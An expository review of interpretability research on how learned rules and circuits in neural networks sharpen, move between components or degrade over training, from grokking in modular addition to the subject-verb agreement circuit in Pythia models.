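Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that ridge regression is a rough approximation of the memorising formula. Both can be written as a sum of terms of increasing degree in the numbers of the sequence. The first term applies the average training task. The degree-three term multiplies each earlier output by its input and sums the results, giving an estimate of the current task that also works for new tasks. It recovers a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the ridge answer, where $L$ is now the number of earlier pairs and $d$ the number of dimensions. For 16 pairs in eight dimensions, that is 64 percent. Higher terms pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

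Simple terms are easier to learn, so a network passes through something close to ridge regression on its way to memorising. Turnbull and Simon observed this even in a network whose hidden features stay fixed at random values, so training can't build a circuit. On their account, the general rule remains part of the final function, but later terms override it on new tasks. If so, a change in the network's answers would not prove that it had lost the earlier computation. But this does not make the old rule readable, because a term in a formula need not correspond to any separable part of a transformer.

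They also trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks. With ordinary Gaussian tasks, the transformers approached ridge regression and then memorised the tasks. When the researchers removed the kurtosis from the set, so that its fourth-order statistics matched those of an ideal Gaussian distribution, the transformer kept generalising throughout training. The number of tasks was the same in both cases, and the small difference in the best achievable loss did not explain the result. The trade-off could account for this only if complexity depended on more than the number of stored tasks.

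### When the simple rule stays

If the trade-off account is right, a simple rule should disappear when a more complex one achieves a lower loss and the network has the time and capacity to learn it. The simple rule should stay if extra complexity would not lower the loss. The model that received a new task with every sequence is the clearest test, because no predictor can beat ridge regression in that setting. It kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, although it had no weight decay to penalise complexity.

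Carroll and colleagues describe earlier work by Hoogland and colleagues on a similar but smaller transformer, also trained on unlimited tasks. Late in training, its outputs on ordinary sequences stayed roughly stable while the learning coefficient fell. Many weights in several parts of the network dropped to zero, which concentrated the computation on fewer dimensions of the residual stream. This looks more like sharpening than dispersal, though it doesn't show how many components the rule depends on.

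A readable structure can also become slightly less exact even when no rival rule competes with it. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a source with three hidden states. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and a linear probe could read these probabilities from the network's activations. The probe's error kept falling in 16 runs of 10 million steps. In a single run of 100 million steps, it fell for about 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off.

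Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was moving towards a representation close to the ideal one, which a finite transformer can't reproduce exactly. If the ideal is at 0 on a number line and a network moves from 10 towards $-1$, its distance from the ideal falls to zero and then rises to 1. The probe would then recover the structure best partway through training, even though the network never changed its strategy or spread the structure over more units.

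## Modular addition, where the rule becomes easier to read

Small networks that learn modular addition are the best-understood case against the conjecture. They usually memorise first and switch to a rule much later, and the rule then becomes easier to find as training continues. In the regression experiments, by contrast, continued training often led a network away from a simple rule and towards memorised tasks.

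Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number $P$ and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this. The networks soon gave perfect answers on the training examples but failed on new ones. After much more training, they began to get the new ones right too. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

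Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. $P$ was 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. It quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs but approached 100 percent on the other pairs only after about 10,000 epochs.

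### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. It does the same for $b$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, ... winds around the circle before it returns to 0.
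2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $u$ is the angle for $a$ and $v$ is the angle for $b$, two identities from trigonometry give

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$
$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct and smaller otherwise.
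4. The network adds up these values over several frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit, the score that determines how probable the network considers that answer.

With $P=7$, the sum 5 + 4 should give 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their cosines are $-0.223$ and $-0.901$, and their sines are $-0.975$ and $-0.434$. The first identity gives $(-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) \approx -0.22$, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. The network never has to compute a remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

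| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer is only 0.38 ahead of its neighbours. Adding frequency 3, which puts those neighbours far away on the circle, increases the lead over the best wrong answer to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters more when $P$ is 113, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

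Five frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, correspond to ten directions in the neurons' activations. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73). When they instead kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value.

The rule is compact when described by its five frequencies, but it occupies most of the layer's neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each have one frequency that accounts for more than 85 percent of the variation in their activity. A researcher who ablated neurons one by one, without considering frequencies, might have called the rule distributed.

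### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Knowing the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and use two measures to track how far the network relied on the rule. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it is low once the rule works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network can fit those pairs by memorisation, because a memorised solution is spread over many frequencies and hardly depends on any five.

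| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built the rule thousands of epochs before its test accuracy improved. Until cleanup, the memorised solution still contributed wrong answers on pairs outside the training set. Test accuracy rose suddenly when weight decay removed that solution.

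Cleanup is the opposite of dispersal. When it began, the network already got every training pair right and computed the rule, and further training removed much of what surrounded the rule. The Gini coefficient of the embedding and output weights, measured across frequencies, rose sharply during cleanup. This coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few have nearly all the strength.

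Training may have only uncovered the rule, not sharpened it. The Gini coefficient can't distinguish these possibilities, because the same matrices served both the rule and the memorised answers. The researchers also took the key frequencies from the finished network, so if an earlier version of the rule had used other frequencies, their measures would have counted it as memorisation. Either way, someone trying to read the network would have found the rule easier to isolate at epoch 14,000 than at epoch 9,000.

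This sharpening depended on regularisation. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise. Without weight decay or other regularisation, they did not generalise at all in these experiments, though other researchers have seen grokking without regularisation. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drove both.

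Weight decay helped here because the rule needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of pairs does. But as in the earlier example of parallel paths, weight decay doesn't favour concentrating a signal over splitting it evenly, and the finished network uses few frequencies but hundreds of neurons. A further experiment could switch weight decay off after cleanup to test whether the rule stays as clean.

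### When the same pressure removes the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of squared weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, which makes it more confident. But larger logits need larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm, and training strengthens efficient circuits at the expense of inefficient ones.

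A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new pair, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows. The rule covers new pairs without additional storage. Suppose the rule needs a norm of 20 to reach a certain logit, while memorising needs 15 for 500 pairs and 30 for 4,000. Leaving out $\alpha$, the penalty for the rule is 200 in both cases, while the penalty for memorising is 112.5 with 500 pairs and 450 with 4,000. Weight decay would therefore favour memorising the small set and using the rule for the large one. This resembles the trade-off between loss and complexity in the regression experiments, with weight size as the measure of complexity.

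To check the assumption, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on training sets large enough that the trigonometric rule produced nearly all of the logits. The norm needed for a given logit grew with the size of the training set in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the networks that used the rule. Results varied a lot between runs, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the rule.

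To explain the delay, the theory also requires the rule to be slower to learn. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits of adjustable strength, the delay disappeared when both grew equally fast, and the rule never took over when it was the less efficient of the two.

The most surprising prediction is that a network will lose the rule if it continues training on too few examples, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until every answer was right, then continued on random subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each of seven sizes. The subsets contained no new examples, so there was no new task to overwrite the old one.

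On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell close to zero, although the networks still got every training pair right. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6 to 8 percent of the total, some runs settled at around 70 percent accuracy. Networks trained on larger subsets kept the rule. The strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, made almost no difference to the subset size at which the change occurred. The theory predicts this, because multiplying $\alpha$ by ten multiplies the penalty on both circuits by ten. The researchers found similar transitions on many other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

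A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same 70 percent, more than twice as many as a network that already had the rule. A network can evidently keep a rule on data that would hardly be enough to learn it. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

In ungrokking, memorisation seems to replace the rule. The researchers split the logits into a part that fits the trigonometric pattern and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. The ratio between the two changed by six orders of magnitude as they varied the size of the training set. They warn that this method overstates the rule's contribution. The method also uses only the network's outputs, so it can't show whether the rule's circuit spread out as it weakened.

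This result makes it harder to claim that weight decay keeps a rule readable. The same penalty produced the cleanup when data was plentiful and favoured memorisation when data was scarce. A developer who continued training a model on a narrow dataset could therefore lose a rule without changing any setting that seemed to protect it.

### Training for millions of steps

Varma and colleagues also trained one network on 1,532 pairs for more than 30 million epochs. Its test accuracy stayed near 55 percent for about 10 million epochs, then rose to 100 percent while the norm of its weights dropped abruptly. They suspect that training had found a more efficient circuit for the same rule, which would be relocation in this report's terms. Much later the test loss rose again, and they don't know why.

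Prakash and Martin (2025) report a clearer late decline, which they call anti-grokking, in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, for 10 million steps and without weight decay. Accuracy on new images peaked after about a million steps, then fell to about 50 percent, while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. In a controlled comparison, a small amount of weight decay prevented most of this decline. Accuracy on new images dipped slightly after the peak and then held steady.

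They analysed the spectrum of each weight matrix, which describes how strongly the layer amplifies signals in different directions. They did not look for a circuit in this network. They then shuffled the entries of each matrix and recomputed its spectrum. Shuffling destroys any pattern, so a direction that still stands out must come from a few extremely large weights. They call these outliers correlation traps and found them only in the declining phase. One weight in the first layer had reached $-14.8$.

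In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report that some first-layer units in the digit network had come to resemble particular digits, which suggests that the network was memorising typical examples. They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, with the same dimensions as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed. Its average test accuracy fell from 97 percent in the successful phase to 68 percent in the late one. That is still far above the accuracy of guessing, which is less than 1 percent, although they describe the fall as a collapse to chance.

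They did examine the frequencies in this network, at three checkpoints. The rule used three frequencies, and each appears twice in their analysis, together with its mirror image. Adding up their figures gives the share of each matrix's strength that lay at those frequencies:

| | Before generalising | At the peak | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Embedding | 28% | 89% | 12% |
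| Output matrix | 28% | over 99% | 14% |

This result comes closest to dispersal of all the results on modular addition. The same frequencies remained the strongest, but most of the matrices' strength now lay outside them. In Prakash and Martin's own numbers, the share of the attention keys' strength at the rule's frequencies also fell, from about 89 percent to 14 percent, which doesn't support their argument that the keys stayed tightly tied to those frequencies.

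The share could have fallen without the rule itself spreading out. The strongest component of the keys grew by a factor of 43 to 94, depending on the head, so the part of the keys that carried the rule may have kept its size or even grown while other parts grew much more. Averaged over all pairs, the logits still favoured the correct answer, and the rule's frequencies were far stronger in them than before. The rule may therefore have survived intact while the network added a large amount of harmful computation, the opposite of what happens in cleanup.

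Measuring restricted loss could distinguish these possibilities. If the network answered new pairs correctly when only the three frequencies were kept in its logits, the rule would still be there. Prakash and Martin did not test this or ablate any part of the circuit, and they don't state how much weight decay they used on modular addition. If they used none, the decline would fit the conjecture's "unless" clause, but if they used as much as Nanda and colleagues, the decline would mean that weight decay can't preserve a clean rule indefinitely.

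### States that merge in a recurrent network

Networks can also develop a sharper structure without weight decay. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones and output whether the number of ones is odd. The two-state automaton described earlier solves essentially the same problem. They trained one network, with 100 ReLU units, on every string of up to ten symbols. With enough training data, such networks could answer correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

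To see how this happened, the researchers treated each distinct pattern of activity as a state and recorded which state followed which. Two strings that produced the same pattern counted as one state, because the network could no longer distinguish them. Early in training, the network had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then developed a separate state for every string, forming a tree. A complete tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 states, including the starting one. Just as the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, until the tree had become a finite automaton and the network could handle strings of any length.

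The merging happens because the network is continuous. The strings "11" and "0110" both contain an even number of ones, so the correct outputs after them are the same whatever comes next. If the network already produces the correct outputs for one string, then moving the other string's activity pattern closer to the first one's also moves its output towards the right answer. When the two patterns are already close, this can be the quickest way to lower the loss.

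Van Rossem and Saxe derived conditions for such a merger. The two strings must lead to the same later outputs and be long enough, the training set must be large, and the initial weights must be small. In their experiment, all 103,460 pairs of patterns that merged met the first condition. Patterns for very short strings sometimes stayed separate, so the automaton could contain redundant states.

Their theory contains no weight decay or noise, which counts against the idea that a readable structure needs an explicit penalty to form. It does require small initial weights, so the training setup still matters. The parity task also differs from the counting task discussed earlier, where networks left a perfect solution because they could fit chance deviations in the training sample. The parity task has no such deviations. A network that follows the rule exactly has zero loss on every string, so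 ordinary gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

The set of states became simpler, but each state is still a pattern over up to 100 units. The extracted automaton would look the same even if every unit took part in every state. As with the frequencies in modular addition, this simplification is visible only in a suitable description of the network.

### Why language models may behave differently

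These tasks have exact rules, and following them can bring the training loss almost to zero. Language modeling has no such rule. Agreement between subject and verb has exceptions, and even a perfect grasp of grammar leaves most of the uncertainty about the next word. Varma and colleagues point out that efficiency is harder to define in that setting, because no single circuit gets all the training examples right.

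The change in modular addition is so abrupt because there are two groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in how quickly they are learned and how efficient they are. A network could then still be cleaning up after one rule while it learns another that uses the same neurons.

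Language models also train on most passages far fewer times than Nanda and colleagues' network trained on its examples. That network was trained on the same 3,830 or so pairs up to 40,000 times, which made memorisation easy and left a large memorised solution to remove. When the researchers supplied enough data, test loss fell along with training loss instead of long after it. A separate cleanup phase may therefore be less pronounced in language models or hard to detect.

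Researchers could read the addition network because they had the right mathematical description. When they looked at frequencies instead of neurons, five stood out. Barez and colleagues classify this as a toy-model result, and Nanda and colleagues stress that it took a lot of manual effort and that their measures apply only to this task. Nobody knows of a comparable set of frequencies for grammar. A grammatical rule might become sharper in a description nobody has thought to use, even while every count of neurons or heads suggested that it was dispersing. Anyone who claims that language models become sparser with training therefore has to specify what they are counting.

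## The subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia

A grammar rule in a language model is a more realistic test of whether readable structure lasts than modular addition is. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and of ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. It estimates how many neurons the rule depends on at successive checkpoints, a measurement that the work on drift and in-context learning lacks. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and 8,192 neurons. Pythia-410M has 24 narrower layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons.

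### Measuring the size of the circuit

The sentences put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, here "The guards near the doctors". The model should prefer "is", "was" or "has" after the first and "are", "were" or "have" after the second. Yao and colleagues searched for the circuit with 400 such pairs and tested it on 192 others.

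A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. The second noun is the same in both, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer the same verb form both times and score zero. High accuracy therefore rules out nearest-noun agreement, the most obvious alternative to the rule.

The agreement gap measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If $b$ is a sentence, $s$ is its partner, and $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$ are the verbs that fit them, the gap on $b$ is

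$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right]$$

$G^s$ is the same quantity when the model reads $s$, so it should be negative. In the finished Pythia-1B, the two values are 3.48 and $-3.48$. A gap of 3.48 means the right verb is about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

Two interventions then test a set of components $C$. One replaces the activations of $C$ with their averages over many sentences, and the other replaces them with the activations from the partner sentence:

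$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

Necessity is 100 percent if averaging removes the preference entirely. Sufficiency is 100 percent if the swap has the same effect as changing the subject itself. For example, averaging the output of one head in the finished model lowers the gap to 1.15, so its necessity is $(3.48-1.15)/3.48$, or 67 percent. Swapping in its output from the partner sentence changes the gap to $-1.25$, which gives a sufficiency of $(3.48+1.25)/6.96$, or 68 percent.

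Nobody can test every possible set of neurons, so Yao and colleagues first ranked them with a cheap estimate. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient, which says how strongly the gap would respond to a small change in that activation. They then intervened jointly on the $k$ top-ranked neurons, $C_k$, and defined the size of the circuit as

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k), \mathrm{Suff}(C_k)) \geq 50\%\}$$

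They tried only powers of two and interpolated between them, so the numbers are estimates. The count also covers only what neurons do at the subject's position.

### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

Up to step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, and each got less than 2 percent of the pairs right. The median accuracy of the ten 410M runs reached 96.9 percent by step 2,000 and fell to 91.7 percent by the end of training, though the median gap was almost the same (3.35 and 3.39). Pythia-1B's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. The errors at the end involved a noun nearer the verb that differed in number from the subject. That noun had therefore apparently gained a little influence, but the models still followed the original rule.

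Meanwhile, the number of neurons needed for half the effect fell sharply.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, median of ten runs | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
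| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In all 11 runs, the circuit was smaller at the end of training than at step 2,000. Most of the decrease came before step 18,000, although seed 5 took much longer. The early circuits were "diffuse" only compared with the later ones, since 555 neurons are less than half a percent of the 131,072 in Pythia-1B.

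As the circuit shrank, most of the neurons left in it had been there earlier. All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's circuit at step 18,000 had belonged to the larger circuit at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final circuit. This fits the definition of sharpening.

The decrease could be an artefact if the gradient estimate ranked neurons less accurately early in training, because more of the top-ranked neurons would then have little effect. Yao and colleagues tested this by computing the ranking in another way. At step 2,000, the top 16 neurons accounted for about a tenth of the necessity gained by adding a pool of 1,024 neurons to the heads. By the end of training, the top 16 accounted for just over half. Both rankings gave nearly the same figures, but the check is only partial because both rely on gradients.

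Counting neurons only at the subject is a bigger limitation. During training, neurons at the preposition and at the last word also gained influence on the verb. When the researchers raised the threshold from 50 to 70 percent, Pythia-1B's count rebounded at the final checkpoint, probably because the finished model relies more on neurons at the last word. The subject's part of the circuit shrank, but nobody has measured the size of the whole circuit at every checkpoint.

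### Circuits that grew again

The decrease was uneven. Pythia-1B's circuit grew from 21 neurons at step 18,000 to 41 at step 50,000, including 20 of the original 21. The circuit also grew between step 50,000 and the end of training in two 410M runs that had no unusual trouble. Seed 2 went from 23 neurons to 48 and kept all 23, while seed 9 went from 36 to 58 and kept 34.

Dispersal should look like a circuit keeping its old members and adding new ones, though these circuits remained far smaller than at step 2,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that unstable estimates may explain some of the increases. That is plausible for a number interpolated between 32 and 64, and repeating the estimates on different sentences would help settle the question.

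The increases in seeds 3 and 4 have a clearer cause. In both runs, the training loss spiked, at about step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4, and the neuron counts jumped at the same points. Seed 3 kept making verbs agree, and its circuit then shrank again. But none of the 12 neurons it had used at step 50,000 were in the final circuit, so the rule had moved. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. Its final circuit had 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 it had used at step 50,000.

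Both runs were already known as outliers with poor benchmark results. They are informative here because seed 3 went through the shrinking process twice. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign of a general pressure towards sparsity once a model has learned agreement, but they don't identify the pressure. They guess that a diffuse circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

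### The signal moves to another head

The model also has to carry the subject's number to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, three heads did most of the carrying. Layer numbers start at 0, so L15H7 is head 7 in the last layer. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency, in percent.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | below 1.7 |
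| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | below 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The subject-verb agreement signal moved from two heads in the last layer to one head two layers earlier. At step 18,000, midway through the move, all three heads carried a noticeable share of the signal. A researcher who compared only steps 5,000 and 18,000 could easily have concluded that it was dispersing over more heads.

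Yao and colleagues tested which heads carried each neuron's effect. They swapped in the neuron's activation from the partner sentence, then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that neuron fixed. If the effect disappeared the second time, it had run through that head. Early in training, the important neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Later they acted through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end mostly through L13H7. Neurons could therefore keep their role in agreement while the heads they acted through changed.

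The new route is also less direct. The early heads took grammatical number almost entirely from the subject's position. By the end of training, L13H7 took about half as much from the preposition as from the subject, so part of the signal reached the head through the preposition.

In all ten 410M runs, the set of three most important heads at the end of training differed from the set at step 2,000. The most important head changed in six of the runs, but not in a consistent direction. The new head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

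In eight of these ten runs, the leading head at the end of training also scored lower than the leading head at step 2,000. The median fell from 69 to 54 percent. Yao and colleagues don't discuss this, but it suggests that the transport of number may have spread over more heads while the neurons at the subject became fewer. A single head's score can't establish that. It would take a count like $k_{50}$ for heads, the size of the smallest group that reaches a fixed threshold at each checkpoint.

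### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the finished Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues then put together a much smaller circuit by hand. It has three parts:

1. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. They stay near zero for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns, so they mark the plural and leave the singular unmarked.
2. L13H7 carries the signal to the last word of the prompt.
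3. Eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Three favour the right form and five oppose it. Averaging out all five opponents increases the agreement gap by about 25 percent.

This circuit has a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. The whole pathway it belongs to has about 6,000 times as many neurons and reaches 83 and 88 percent, respectively. Within the head, nearly everything relevant lies along one of 256 dimensions. Averaging that dimension alone gives a necessity of 71 percent, while averaging the other 255 slightly increases the gap.

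The count of 18 neurons covers only the pathway through L13H7. It leaves out L15H2, the neurons at the preposition, and the first layer's neurons, which may construct the plural feature. The researchers also chose some candidates by hand and did not build an equivalent circuit for an early checkpoint, so comparing these 18 neurons with the 555 at step 2,000 would greatly exaggerate the change.

The circuit also works on sentences that weren't used to find it. Its necessity and sufficiency are between 76 and 89 percent when a relative clause separates subject and verb, as in "The guard that the doctor liked". On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity is 73 percent and its sufficiency is 82 percent. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cuts the sufficiency to 42 percent. The neurons that determine the verb may work only right after a noun phrase.

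It is also unclear whether the circuit is used only for agreement. A neuron that detects plural nouns could help the model choose "they" over "it" as well as "are" over "is". Yao and colleagues ablated these neurons but measured only the effect on agreement.

### Other circuits in the same models

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), tracked circuits for four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It measured circuit size by counting whole heads and MLP layers instead of neurons. By that count, some circuits stayed the same size and others fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern by task or model. The decrease in the agreement circuit's size may therefore be visible only when smaller units are counted.

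A more detailed analysis covers one task, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that John has appeared twice, and others use this information to make later heads attend less to John. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads make "John" a less likely prediction.

In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the algorithm. The shares were generally above 50 percent and stayed stable across checkpoints, even as the heads carrying out the steps changed. This is strong evidence that the algorithm stayed the same while moving between heads, but they tested its stability only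 on this task, not on agreement.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a circuit in Pythia-1B that consolidated during training. The model reads a string of nested brackets and has to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent open one. Starting from an ablated model, the researchers restored attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, always choosing the most helpful, until they recovered 80 percent of the intact model's preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. This took 24 of the model's 144 components at step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the end of training.

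This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for agreement, because the model was still learning the task. Even at the end of training, it predicted the right closing bracket only about 60 percent of the time with four kinds of bracket. A search that adds the best component at each step can also miss the smallest set.

As in the agreement circuit, the heads changed roles. In layer 7, ablating head 4 did the most damage at step 1,000, while ablating head 5 or head 2 had little effect. Ablating head 5 did the most damage at step 3,000, and ablating head 2 did the most at step 5,000. By step 32,000, removing head 4 improved the model's preference for the correct bracket. Ji and colleagues report the circuit's size at only five checkpoints because they were mainly interested in how such circuits relate to the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from the regression experiments.

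### Redundancy and self-repair

Single-head ablations can be misleading because of redundant copies of a mechanism or because of self-repair, also called the hydra effect. In self-repair, later components change their output when an earlier one is removed, which offsets part of the damage. This happens while the model processes a prompt, without any change to its weights.

Ablating a head can understate how much it contributes if later neurons partly cancel its output. Suppose a head adds 3 to the preference for "are" and later neurons subtract a third of whatever the head adds. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by only 2. The five opposing neurons in Pythia-1B might have this effect, because they respond to the number signal that reaches the last word, but nobody has tested that.

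Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair could help explain why performance stays stable while heads lose their roles. If one head gets slightly worse and another can compensate, the loss barely rises, so training does little to correct the first head. The second head could then take over gradually without a visible drop in accuracy. They left this idea for later work, and it remains a conjecture about the handovers in Pythia.

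The bracket circuit is an example of redundancy. When Ji and colleagues removed each of the eight first-layer heads separately at step 32,000, the drops in the model's preference for the right bracket added up to only 0.08. Removing all eight together lowered the preference by 2.80, out of a total of 3.55. By the end of training, the separate drops added up to 1.33 and the joint drop was 1.56, while the total had hardly changed. Ablating single heads would therefore have missed almost all of the group's effect at step 32,000, but not at the end.

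The heads' contributions had become closer to additive, which makes them easier to study. But these figures come from setting the heads' outputs to zero. In a separate test on the finished model, replacing the outputs with their average at each position reduced the preference by only 3.9 percent on artificial strings. Much of what these heads supply may therefore be a constant signal that later layers rely on, rather than information about particular brackets.

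Induction heads also show signs of handovers. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, identified the training examples that most influenced an induction head and retrained small Pythia models without those examples or with extra copies of them. Removing them delayed the head's formation and duplicating them sped it up, but the heads eventually reached similar strength. In Pythia-14M, the changes to individual heads were small and mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's induction score was 0.26 lower, while other heads' scores rose.

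Chen and colleagues present this as a preliminary observation that a head seems to hand off its role. They appear to compare models trained on different data. If so, the comparison shows that the role can end up in other heads, but not that it moved between them during a single run.

### Changes in kind

A head can also change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads. A function-vector head produces a representation of the task a prompt calls for, which would be naming a capital in the country-and-capital prompts described earlier.

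Yin and Steinhardt speculated that copying helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. Copying is probably not essential, since Şahin and colleagues' model did well on tasks like naming capitals despite having little incentive to copy. But if a head switches from copying to the more complex mechanism, the label "induction head" no longer fits it, even if the model can still copy using other heads. The copying rule has then been replaced in that head, though it may have moved to others.

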